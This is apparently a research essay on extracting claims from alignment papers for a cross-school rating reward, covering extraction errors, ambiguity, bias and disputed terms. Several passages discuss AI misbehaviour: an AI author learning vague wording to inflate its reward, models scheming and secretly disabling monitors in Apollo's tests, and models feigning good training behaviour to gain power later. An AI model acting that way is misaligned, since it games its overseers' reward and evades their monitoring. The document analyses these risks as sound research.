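In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026) also checked for omissions. They extracted facts from the conclusions of medical reviews and from AI-written answers to the same questions. Their system splits each sentence into facts, replaces words such as "it" with what they refer to, and restores any missing comparison or condition. For C1, this last step would add "compared with the same model before fine-tuning" if the extractor had left that unclear. Two doctors examined 469 facts from 200 sentences and judged 96.4% of the facts faithful to the source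 and 96.0% complete. The facts covered the whole content of 98.0% of the sentences, and did so without repetition for 90.5%.

The veterinary study *VetScore* found flaws in 11 of 120 segments, and in five of these the meaning had shifted. One sentence linked early death to the combination of old age and a brain lesion, but the extractor produced separate claims that each factor raised the risk. Another described the evidence for using low-dose ketamine for abdominal pain in horses as limited, and the extractor turned this into the claim that vets use ketamine for that purpose, which the sentence had not asserted. Two more had lost the link between a conclusion and its evidence.

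An extractor could make a similar mistake in alignment research by reading "fine-tuning combined with monitoring cut deceptive answers" and deriving that monitoring alone cut them. With problems in 9% of segments, about 85% of texts with 20 segments would contain at least one, if the problems occurred independently.

Some projects accept a much higher error rate. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted research proposals from machine-learning papers to test whether language models can recognise flawed methods. They told the extractor to stay close to the original wording, split each extracted hypothesis and experimental plan into claims, and had a model check every claim against passages from the paper. They kept a proposal if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims. That threshold may be adequate for filtering a large dataset, but in a reward it would allow up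 to three claims in ten to be unsupported. The check also cannot find omissions, because it only tests whether the paper supports the extracted claims.

Language models have a more worrying habit when they restate research more freely. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result, which C1 can illustrate:

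- A *generic* drops any limit on whom or what the result covers: "Fine-tuned models are less deceptive."
- A change to the *present tense* turns one observation into a standing fact: "Fine-tuning cuts deceptive answers on held-out prompts."
- An *action-guiding* version turns a finding into advice: "Developers should fine-tune models to reduce deception."

None of these follows from C1. Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion of some kind. When they simply asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 of the 100 summaries contained one, an excess of 45 percentage points. Across three newer models (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B) and several prompts, the excess ranged from 26 to 73 points. The Claude models had the lowest figures, from −1 to 20. Expert summaries of medical articles did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds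 of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly made this worse. DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67 points and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 instead of 0.7 worked better, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

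These results probably overstate the danger for claim extraction. Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, so their models are old, and a free-form summary leaves far more room for rewording than splitting a sentence does. The doctors' 96.4% for faithfulness also suggests a smaller danger. But an instruction such as "be accurate" may not preserve the hedges.

An extractor can also lose hedges by reading the wrong part of a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study covers one model and one publisher. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came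 into use. A claim could therefore match the abstract and still misrepresent the paper. For alignment research, the extractor should probably work from the full text, including the limitations section.

### Errors that favour one school

Some extraction errors, such as an unresolved "this scenario", a repeated claim or a badly split sentence, are close to random. They can happen anywhere in a text, and there is no obvious reason they would help one school more than another. They make the score of a single text less reliable but should largely cancel out over many texts.

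Lost hedges are different because they nearly always make a claim stronger. Suppose the author writes "Fine-tuning may reduce deception in more capable models" and the extractor drops "may". All three schools could endorse the original, but the theory school would probably reject the stronger version, which would lower the cross-school score. The theorists would seem to be blocking agreement, although they had rejected a claim the author never made. Hedging would also have no effect on the author's reward, so the author would have little reason to hedge.

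What an extractor leaves out can also favour a school. An extractor that keeps only verifiable statements would fill the list with measurements, the kind of progress the empirical school values most. It could drop a sentence such as "This result may not hold for a model that can recognise the test" as unverifiable or as background, though a theorist may want to endorse that sentence more than any other. Jung and colleagues' system removes facts with no direct bearing on the question. That is reasonable for a medical question with an agreed scope, but alignment schools disagree about what is relevant.

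An extractor can make a text appear more accurate than it is by correcting its errors. Huang warns that this would happen if a text gave the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the extractor wrote the correct one. In the invented example, an extractor might replace "more honest" with "gave fewer deceptive answers", which an interpretability researcher would consider a correction. C2 would then pass with all three schools, and the author would get credit for caution it had not shown. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, which would help here because raters could see what the extractor had added.

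To find out whether extraction errors tend to push scores up or down, a designer could compare scores before and after correction, as *VetScore* did. Its corrections lowered five scores, raised two and left four unchanged, and the largest change was a fall from 1.00 to 0.73. Eleven cases are too few to establish a pattern. On a panel, raters would vote on both the faulty and the corrected claims, and the designer would calculate the average change in each school's endorsement share. If the averages were all near zero, the errors would be roughly neutral. If corrections repeatedly raised the theorists' endorsement and nobody else's, the extractor would have been making the text look worse to the theorists.

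People from every school should make the corrections, because a phrase one researcher regards as padding may be a necessary condition to another. The designer should also test the checkers, whether they are people or models. Karimov and colleagues gave their planted claims to a language model from a different company than the extractor's, and it rejected 43 of the 44. The same test would be more informative for a panel if the planted errors were small, such as a missing hedge, condition or limitation, and if the designer recorded which ones the checkers from each school noticed.

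## What should the extractor do when a sentence has two readings?

A checker can compare a claim with its source only if the source has a definite meaning. C3, "The method can help to align more capable systems", arguably doesn't have one. Researchers could take it in at least two ways:

- **3a:** The method is of some use for the next generation of similar models.
- **3b:** The method will hold for systems far beyond human ability.

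Each of these is a *reading*, a proposition that a reasonable person could take the sentence to state. Reading 3a is closer to the wording, because "can help" is a weak claim. But many theorists would look for something like 3b in the closing sentence of an alignment paper, since they mainly want to know whether a method works on systems that nobody can safely test.

An extractor that replaces C3 with 3a or 3b largely decides the vote. Most raters in all three schools could endorse 3a, but nearly every theorist would reject 3b, so the cross-school score would depend more on the extractor than on the author. The raters would not know this, because they would see only the reading the extractor picked. If the extractor instead copies C3 word for word, each rater chooses a reading privately, and the schools may end up voting on different claims.

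3a would probably pass the entailment test and 3b would probably fail, because "can help" doesn't imply "will hold". That makes 3a the safe choice for an extractor, but it isn't neutral, because a theorist might agree that the sentence literally means 3a and still object that people will cite it for 3b.

### Where a second reading comes from

Three kinds of ambiguity matter for extraction:

| Kind | Example | Two readings |
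|---|---|---|
| **Referential:** a word could refer to more than one thing | "We combined fine-tuning with monitoring, but it failed on longer tasks." | The monitoring failed, or the whole combination did. |
| **Structural:** the grammar allows more than one way of grouping the words | "Fine-tuning and monitoring cut deception and sycophancy." | Each method cut both failures, or the first cut deception and the second cut sycophancy. |
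| **Scope:** it is unclear which of two words, such as "all" and "not", governs the other | "All the tests did not detect deception." | No test detected it, or at least one test missed it. |

Structural ambiguity can also obscure who is making a claim. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John emphasized the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The point about mentorship could be John's or the writer's. Similarly, a research paper might say that a second team confirmed the fall in deception, "showing that the method generalises". A rater would probably give that conclusion more weight if the second team had drawn it.

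C3 has a scope problem because "more capable systems" comes without "some" or "all". Let M(x) mean that x is more capable than the tested model, and H(x) that the method can help to align x. The sentence could then mean either of these:

On the first reading, the method can help align at least one system that is more capable, or ∃x(M(x) ∧ H(x)). On the second, it can help align every system that is more capable, or ∀x(M(x) → H(x)).

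The first reading is even weaker than 3a, since a single slightly better model would make it true. The second reading is close to 3b, because "every more capable system" includes any that are far beyond human ability.

The words "help" and "more capable" add vagueness, which is a different problem from ambiguity. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) explain the distinction in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no particular height at which it starts to apply. Many words have both problems. Even after a reader takes "harmful" to mean emotional harm, some cases will be borderline. Similarly, a rater who settles on the "every more capable system" reading of C3 still has to decide how much help counts as help.

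### How Claimify handles ambiguity

Metropolitansky and Larson believe that their extractor, Claimify, is the first to identify sentences with several readings and judge when the context cannot settle which is correct. After removing unverifiable content, Claimify gives a language model the sentence, up to five preceding sentences and the question that the text answers. The model checks for referential and structural ambiguity and, for each case, judges whether readers with the same context would probably agree on an interpretation.

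In one Claimify example, a sentence credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at companies A and B. It could mean that each company advanced in both fields or in only one. If the context explains that A makes solar panels and B helps farms use less water, readers would probably match energy to A and agriculture to B, so the model rewrites the sentence that way. If the context only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", readers couldn't tell which meaning was intended. The model then labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated", and Claimify discards all of it, including any parts that were clear.

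Claimify puts brackets around the words it infers, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". These brackets would at least let a panel see the extractor's choice of reading. If the extractor wrote "The method can help to align more capable systems [of the next generation]", a theorist could object that the author never set that limit.

Agreement among readers seems a sound standard, but Claimify has a model simulate the readers. It runs this step three times and keeps the sentence if at least two runs find no unresolvable ambiguity. Three runs of the same model are likely to rest on the same assumptions. For alignment research, the choice of simulated readers also matters. Ten empirical researchers might all choose 3a and ten theorists 3b, and the sentence would still be ambiguous even though each group agreed internally. A panel would need a stricter standard,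 for example that most readers *in every school* choose the same reading.

C3 might never reach the ambiguity check, because Claimify's first step discards speculation. The instructions for that step give "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as an example of a sentence with nothing to verify, and C3 looks very similar. If C3 did get through, the model could pass it as merely general, because the next step's instructions don't count vagueness or generality as linguistic ambiguity. They also don't list scope ambiguity among the things to check.

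Claimify does well on simpler material. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, adapted five extractors to produce English claims from biographies in English, French, Chinese and Azerbaijani. On 600 sentences, the Claimify version's claims came closest to those human annotators had approved. But Song and colleagues note that hedged statements are rare in biographies, and Metropolitansky and Larson leave measuring how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity to future work.

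### Forcing a single reading

Other extractors resolve every ambiguity they detect. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) addresses names that several people share. If a text credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal in athletics, a page about a different Ann Jansson could support the bare claim "Ann Jansson won a medal". The method first prompts GPT-4 Turbo to check its own knowledge for more than one person or place with the name. If it finds more than one, it adds a distinguishing feature, such as profession or year of birth, to the claim.

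This assumes that the claim has one correct meaning in context and that only one name in it is unclear. Both assumptions are reasonable for biographies. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method forces the model to resolve the ambiguity from its own knowledge, which can introduce errors. The problem is worse for C3, because no stored fact about the world reveals whether this author meant 3a or 3b, so a model forced to choose would be guessing.

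Gunjal and Durrett also propose a rule for choosing between possible rewrites. From a set M of rewrites that all preserve the claim's meaning, it selects the one that the most documents support:

> choose the m in M with the largest |E(m)|, where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m

The rule sensibly selects "Jason Martin, a rugby player" over a version that names one of his former clubs, since fewer documents will mention the club. But it works only if all the rewrites mean the same thing. If a designer used it to choose between 3a and 3b, which differ in meaning, it would select whichever was easier to support, and that would nearly always be the weaker one.

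Adding context to a claim can also add a second claim. One of Gunjal and Durrett's examples is a claim that an album came out in 2018. Rewriting it to stand alone adds that the album was a compilation, so a source that confirms only the date no longer supports the claim. In a test based on ChatGPT answers, they estimate that such additions could cause problems for about 6% of claims. An extractor could do the same to C3 by specifying the method: "The fine-tuning method that made the model more honest can help to align more capable systems." An interpretability researcher might then reject C3 because it repeats C2's claim that the method made the model more honest.

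### Why leaving the sentence out rewards vagueness

A fact-checker can honestly discard a sentence whose ambiguity it can't resolve, and it loses little by doing so. In Metropolitansky and Larson's data, this seems to have removed only about 1% of the sentences, not counting fragments and other malformed text. The writers of those sentences gained nothing from the ambiguity, but an AI author rewarded with the document score would gain from it.

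Suppose the document score is a plain average. If n claims have an average score of m, removing a claim that scores s changes the average by

> (m − s) / (n − 1)

Removing a claim raises the text's score whenever that claim scores below the average. With the earlier invented scores of 80%, 20% and 20%, the text scores 40%. Discarding C3 adds (40 − 20) / 2 = 10 points, raising the score to 50%. The schools disagree on the claims that lower the average, so the author would do best to word those claims ambiguously.

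The author doesn't need to intend any of this. Some of the texts it writes during training will happen to contain a contested claim in a sentence the extractor can't resolve. Those texts get slightly higher rewards, so training makes such sentences more common. Since Claimify discards whole sentences, a single unclear "this" could remove a clear but unpopular claim from the vote.

### Do models resolve ambiguity in a partisan way?

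A model has to notice a second reading before it can treat it fairly, and some evidence suggests that models often don't. *NRR-Phi* (Saito, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists several tests of this ability. AmbiEnt, from 2023, tested whether models could recognise that a sentence was ambiguous and separate its meanings. In another test, DUST, models showed little uncertainty when interpreting sentences that left something open. In dialogues with an unclear reference, models often committed to one reading or covered all of them instead of hedging or asking. These tests used everyday sentences, and AmbiEnt in particular is too old to reveal much about current models.

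Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for what happens when a model gives a single meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to decide which library books contained "sex acts" under a new state law. People and institutions also settle meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because one system can apply the same tendency to a huge number of cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. A panel with one extractor would have all three features unless its designer added a way for raters to object. The argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment to test it.

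A model's choices might also favour one school, and the nearest evidence concerns political parties. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models write 2,000 summaries of 50 European Parliament debates, which contained 1,242 speeches by members of seven party groups. A separate model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech. The match was closer for left-of-centre parties, even after allowing for when each person spoke.

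The measure could also distinguish unfairness by omission, where much of a speech is missing from the reconstruction, from unfairness by misrepresentation, where the reconstruction contains things the speaker never said. Cunningham and colleagues found that the party differences came mainly from omission. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced the advantage of speaking at a favourable point in the debate, but differences between parties remained.

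News summaries show a different pattern. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models sets of articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The summaries contained too little of the centrist perspective and too much of the partisan ones. The largest models were not the fairest, and prompts asking for fairness worked for only some models. With these prompts, summaries from all three model families also mentioned a smaller share of the people and organisations in the articles. The results are fairly rough because they depend on an automatic classifier of political leaning and on labels for whole outlets. A similar tendency in claim extraction could leave out positions between the schools, such as the view that the method will work for a few more generations of models and then fail.

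The most reassuring study also has the most realistic setting. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries that the AI features of three browsers wrote for 13,777 articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary, with no significant difference between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Summaries toned down 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and kept 94.7% of neutral articles neutral.

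But the browsers did not treat attitudes to the two American parties alike:

| Article's stance | Share whose summary was more neutral |
|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 22.6% |

Xia and colleagues point out that this may reflect differences in how the original articles expressed their stances. Even so, the study shows that summaries can be equally accurate for both sides while softening one side's views more often. A panel that checked only the claims' accuracy could miss the same kind of softening.

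None of these studies tests claim extraction between schools of alignment research. A summary must leave out most of its source, but an extractor is supposed to keep everything, so its omissions may be much less serious. Political parties are also far more prominent in a model's training data than the camps within a small research field. A model might therefore not lean toward any school, or it might have a leaning that nobody has looked for.

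### An audit

A designer could test for such a leaning with ambiguous sentences from real alignment papers. Researchers from each school would write down what they think each sentence means, without seeing the others' answers. A researcher from a different school would then check whether each reading is reasonable, to guard against answers that merely make a rival look foolish. The designer would keep only the sentences whose readings differ enough to change votes.

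The extractor would process each sentence in its original context. People who don't know which school wrote which reading would then match the output to one of the readings. They would also need to record when the output matches no reading, when it keeps the ambiguity, and when the extractor returns nothing. The last category is important because Cunningham and colleagues found that omission mattered more than misrepresentation.

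The basic result is how often the extractor chooses each school's reading. The right target may not be an even split, since the papers' authors may have meant 3a more often than 3b. Where possible, the designer should ask them what they meant. Otherwise, the designer could compare the extractor's choices with the best guesses of a mixed group of readers. With 100 sentences and two readings each, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test could detect a strong leaning but not a slight one.

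In a second test, the designer would run the extractor twice on each sentence, changing only the stated author from a well-known theorist to an empirical researcher. This avoids the uncertainty in the browser study, where the articles differed. Suppose the reading changed in 12 of 100 sentences, and in 10 of these it moved towards the named author's school. If the direction were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

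Such a result wouldn't prove that the extractor was unfair. A theorist who writes "more capable systems" probably has superhuman systems in mind, and a careful human reader would also consider who wrote the sentence. The designer should therefore give the same pairs to human readers and measure how much the name changes their readings. For the proposed scheme, the simplest precaution is to remove names and affiliations before extraction, since an AI author belongs to no school.

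### Five remedies

An extractor with no leaning would still have to do something with C3. The designer has five main options, and each gives the AI author a different incentive:

| Remedy | What happens to C3 | What the author could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | Nobody rates it. | Blur any claim that would score badly. |
| Penalize it | It stays on the list with a low fixed score. | Write precisely, or write in ways the detector misses. |
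| Rate every reading | Raters vote on 3a and 3b separately. | Avoid sentences that have an unpopular reading. |
| Use an extractor per school | Each school votes on its own extractor's version. | Write sentences that every school's extractor will interpret kindly. |
| Make the author commit | The author replaces it with 3a, 3b or another definite claim. | Choose the reading that will score best and state it openly. |

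*Penalizing* ambiguity removes the reward for it. If C3 stays on the list with a score of zero, the invented text's score falls from 40% to about 33%, whereas excluding C3 raised it to 50%. But the penalty works only if the detector detects ambiguity reliably. If it ignores vagueness, as Claimify's instructions require, an author can avoid the penalty by replacing ambiguous sentences with vague ones. If it flags too much, careful authors lose points for normal prose.

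*Rating every reading* gives the designer the most information. One precedent is AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions where the task is to find every plausible answer and write a clearer version of the question for each. Saito describes software that stores each possible reading as a separate record, so that anyone can check whether a later step has dropped one. This would help with bookkeeping, but Saito makes clear that the tests do not establish whether the stored readings are correct, distinct or complete. The number of votes needed rises quickly, because a sentence with three independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Somebody might also invent a far-fetched reading to defeat a rival's claim, so a reader from another school should confirm each reading here too.

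*An extractor per school* is probably the worst way to produce a score, though it sounds the fairest. The empirical extractor could turn C3 into 3a, and the theory extractor could turn it into a modest claim of its own. Each school would then endorse its own version, which is how strategic ambiguity succeeded with whole texts. Separate extractors would be more useful for detecting ambiguity, since a sentence is probably ambiguous wherever their lists differ. The designer can then apply one of the other remedies.

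The best default seems to be for the extractor to return C3 to the author with both readings and ask for a clearer sentence before anyone votes. An AI author can answer at once, which avoids the wait there would be with a human author. The author will probably choose 3a because it is easier to endorse, and that is acceptable as long as the new sentence also replaces C3 in the paper. Otherwise raters would approve the modest claim while readers still saw the one that suggests 3b.

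The author should also be free to reject both readings. Sometimes the method should help with the next generation, but nobody knows whether it will help after that. An author who had to choose between 3a and 3b would have to leave out the second point, which theorists may well value most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about precision in general. People with different aims can sometimes work together because they share a term that each understands differently, and settling on one meaning can break the coalition. This is a good argument for leaving some ambiguity in a research programme's mission statement, but a much weaker one for leaving it in a paper's conclusion, where somebody may later rely on 3b to decide whether a system is safe to use.

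Asking the author to commit to one reading won't always work, because the new sentence may be ambiguous too. A reasonable procedure would allow one revision and then ask a reader from each school to restate the result. If the restatements differ in meaning, raters would vote on each one. Only sentences that remain ambiguous would need the extra votes, and if the lowest-scoring reading counts, the author has no reason to stay vague.

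## Do rival schools understand the same claim in the same way?

Asking an author to choose between readings works only if somebody notices that the sentence has more than one. C2, "The model became more honest", could easily escape notice, since a rater from any school would probably call it clear. But "honest" is a *theory-laden term*, a word whose meaning depends on the theory of the person using it. Raters from the three schools could each have a different property in mind:

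- **Answer-honest:** In normal use, the model gives deceptive answers less often. An empirical researcher might mean this.
- **Belief-honest:** The model's statements more often match what it internally represents as true. An interpretability researcher might mean this.
- **Goal-honest:** The model aims to be honest, and would keep that aim in new conditions, even where deception would pay and nobody would find out. A theorist might mean this.

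A model can have one of these properties without the others. If it answers honestly only because it expects somebody to check, it is answer-honest but not goal-honest. If it sincerely repeats a common mistake, it is belief-honest, but a grader who compares answers with the facts may count the mistake against it.

Asking a reader from each school to restate the claim can expose an ordinary ambiguity, but it may not help here. All three could write "The model is now more honest than it was" and conclude that they agree, even if they understand it differently.

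### False agreement and false disagreement

Suppose the three schools hold the same opinions about the model. In each school, 90% of raters think it became answer-honest, 20% think it became belief-honest and 10% think it became goal-honest. If each school votes on its own reading of C2, the endorsement shares are 90%, 20% and 10%, and the cross-school score is 10%. In this *false disagreement*, the author loses most of the reward because the schools interpret one word differently, even though they agree about the model.

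*False agreement* is the opposite error. Suppose the text also reports a result from a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model is saying something it represents as false. Empirical raters trust the test prompts but consider the probe unproven, while interpretability raters trust the probe but think the test is too easy to fool. In each school, 80% of raters endorse C2. If they had voted on separate claims about the model's answers and its internals, each claim might have received 80% support from one school and 30% from the other.

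The philosopher Arne Naess analysed this situation in *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement* (2005). He imagines a speaker who tries to convey a proposition with a sentence, and a listener who replies "yes" or "certainly". The reply shows that the listener accepts their own interpretation of the sentence, which may not be what the speaker meant.

For a training reward, false agreement seems the worse error, because nobody has a reason to complain about a claim that everyone has endorsed. An author who loses points for the word "honest" can recover them by naming the property it measured.

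### Kuhn and his critics

Philosophers of science have argued about a stronger version of this problem since 1962, when Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each claimed that rival theories can be *incommensurable*, or lack a common measure. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, explained that both had wanted to show that words such as "force" and "element" often change meaning from one theory to another. When that happens, they argued, nobody can define all of one theory's terms in the vocabulary of the other.

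*The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an example from Feyerabend that fits C2 closely. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian can both say "The ball fell down." The Aristotelian means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while the Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the Earth's centre of mass. They accept the same sentence but use it to make incompatible statements. Feyerabend also argued that if one theory predicts that the ball fell and the other that it did not, the predictions look contradictory but can't formally contradict each other, because their terms differ in meaning.

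Kuhn first applied the idea to theories on either side of a scientific revolution. He later extended it to neighbouring specialities that exist at the same time, whose members learn to sort the same objects into different kinds. The alignment schools are more like these specialities. In *Road since Structure*, Kuhn says that people need shared categories to communicate without problems, including when they evaluate whether a claim is true. If he is right, a panel should agree on its categories before it votes.

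Howard Sankey's *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* reviews the main replies, including Israel Scheffler's point that two statements can conflict even if their terms differ in meaning, provided the terms refer to the same things. Partial overlap in what they refer to is enough. For C2, all three schools are talking about the same model, and they would probably agree about a model that lied constantly. They diverge on a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, which is one of the cases alignment researchers worry about most.

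Another reply is that translation fails only for a few terms. Rival scientists share the rest of their language and can use it to explain those terms. They may not even need a translation, since a bilingual person can understand an expression that has no equivalent in their other language. Kuhn came to accept much of this. He always held that incommensurable theories can be compared, and he eventually recommended that people learn a rival vocabulary as a second language and keep it separate from their own.

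Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, observed that Kuhn describes pre-revolutionary science brilliantly, but in modern language. He argued that different points of view make sense only if they can be plotted on a common system of coordinates. So Kuhn's scientists, who supposedly live in different worlds, may be "only words apart". Sankey doubts that anyone has established a single case of incommensurability, though he adds that this depends on what counts as one.

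The critics seem mostly right about the alignment schools. Plain English was enough to describe all three kinds of honesty, and a theorist can understand answer-honesty without thinking it worth much. But the critics have in mind scientists who can question one another, whereas raters using the proposed ballot would vote without seeing each other's answers. Until somebody notices that "honest" needs explaining, raters will vote on different meanings of the word, even though they could easily understand each other.

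Part of Kuhn's incommensurability thesis would hold even if rival groups could translate each other's terms perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates incommensurability of meaning from incommensurability of method, where groups disagree about which problems a theory should solve or how to judge a solution. Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists generally want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can share this list and still interpret the qualities differently or give them different weights. Similarly, all three schools could agree that the model became answer-honest and disagree about whether that is progress. A panel should record this as a real disagreement.

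### Banning the disputed word

How can a panel tell a real disagreement from one about words? *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once people draw this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

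Chalmers calls a dispute *verbal* when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. A dispute can also be partly verbal. His test, the *method of elimination*, has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms.
2. In the remaining vocabulary, look for a sentence that the parties still genuinely dispute and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, if they agreed that the new sentence was true, they would accept the original, and if they agreed that it was false, they would reject the original.
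3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can't find one, it was verbal, with one exception for very basic concepts.

When an empirical researcher endorses C2 and an interpretability researcher rejects it, the ban covers "honest" and "truthful", and it should probably also cover "deceptive", which is close to "dishonest". Banning "deceptive" also affects C1, which looked like a plain measurement. Without that word, C1 might become "Fine-tuning cut the share of answers that broke the grader's rule from 40% to 12%", and any careful rater would then ask what the rule was.

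The two researchers may still disagree about this sentence:

> "The model now less often says things that it internally represents as false."

The empirical researcher thinks this is probably true, because it would explain the better answers. The interpretability researcher doubts it. Better tools for reading the model's internals could help settle the question, so the two disagree about a fact rather than words. But this disagreement may not be part of the dispute over C2. To find out, someone could ask the empirical researcher whether the vote would change if the sentence turned out to be false.

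If the answer is "Then I was wrong, and the model didn't become more honest", the two researchers had a factual dispute about C2, and this sentence states it better. If the answer is "It would still be more honest, because its answers improved", their dispute over C2 was about what "honest" means. They also disagree about the model's internals, but settling that wouldn't change the empirical researcher's vote.

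With a theorist, one might try the sentence "The model would give the same answers if it had good reason to believe that nobody would ever check them." Again, the result depends on whether the other researcher would withdraw the vote if this were false. Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another, so a designer can't test C2 once and apply the result to every panel.

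Chalmers's test excludes disagreements that bear on the original claim only through the meaning of the banned word, such as a dispute about how scientists *should* use "planet". But he accepts that the choice of word sometimes has serious consequences, as with "torture" or the terms of a contract. The choice of "honest" could have them too. A company might release a model partly because a report called it honest, so a theorist who accepts every fact in the report may still have good reason to oppose the word. The ballot could include a separate option for this objection, so that nobody mistakes it for doubt about the evidence.

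The other limit is the exception in the third step, which Chalmers calls *vocabulary exhaustion*. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it could leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only very basic concepts. Still, a theorist might feel unable to state a disagreement if the ban covered "goal", "aim", "want" and "try". The theorist could still make predictions about behaviour, but these might leave out what the theorist takes to explain it. Failure to restate the disagreement would then be poor evidence that it was only about words.

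### "Deception" and "scheming" in alignment research

Published definitions differ enough to cause both errors. The 2023 survey *AI Deception*, by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. The definition suits the empirical school, because researchers can look for this pattern of behavior in a model's outputs.

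In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, also from 2023, Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system deceives someone if it intentionally causes that person to believe something false that the system doesn't itself believe. If a model praises bad essays because training rewarded praise, Park and colleagues could call this deception. Ward and colleagues would first need to know whether the model intended to make the reader believe the essays were good, and whether it believed this too.

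Chalmers gives almost the same example with a person. Sue says something false but doesn't believe it to be false. One observer thinks "lie" covers any false statement and says Sue lied. Another says she didn't lie, though the two observers agree on everything Sue did.

These definitions don't correspond exactly to the schools. Ward and colleagues infer belief and intention from how a system would behave in different circumstances, so their definition doesn't require looking inside the model. Members of one school could therefore use "deception" in different senses, and a glossary with one entry per school would not record the difference.

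The meaning of "scheming" varies even more. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses it for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. This is close to the theory school's main worry, because it concerns a goal that would outlast training. In the 2024 paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research use the word for covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding capabilities and objectives. In most tests, they gave the model a goal in its instructions and watched what it did when that goal conflicted with its developers' or users' wishes.

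If a model in such a test secretly switches off a monitoring system to achieve its assigned goal, "The model schemed" is true in Apollo's sense, but the test hasn't shown that the model performed well in training as part of a plan to gain power. Raters who use the two senses could vote differently while agreeing about what the model did. They could also both endorse "This training method reduces scheming", with one thinking of behavior in the test and the other of a hidden long-term plan.

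In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues criticise both the vocabulary and the evidence in research on AI scheming. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes. The ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe is a further risk, because one AI author's usual sense of "scheming" could become standard without any school agreeing to it.

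### Getting raters to vote on the same claim

An *operational definition* replaces a disputed word with a procedure for measuring something. C2 might become "On held-out prompts, the model less often contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally." Raters could still disagree about whether this is true or important, but they would be much less likely to understand it differently.

Naess's work suggests a condition for such replacements. In *Interpretation and preciseness* (1953), he developed the idea that one wording is more precise than another if it admits fewer interpretations. If I(T) is the set of reasonable interpretations of a sentence T, then U is more precise than T when

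> I(U) ⊂ I(T)

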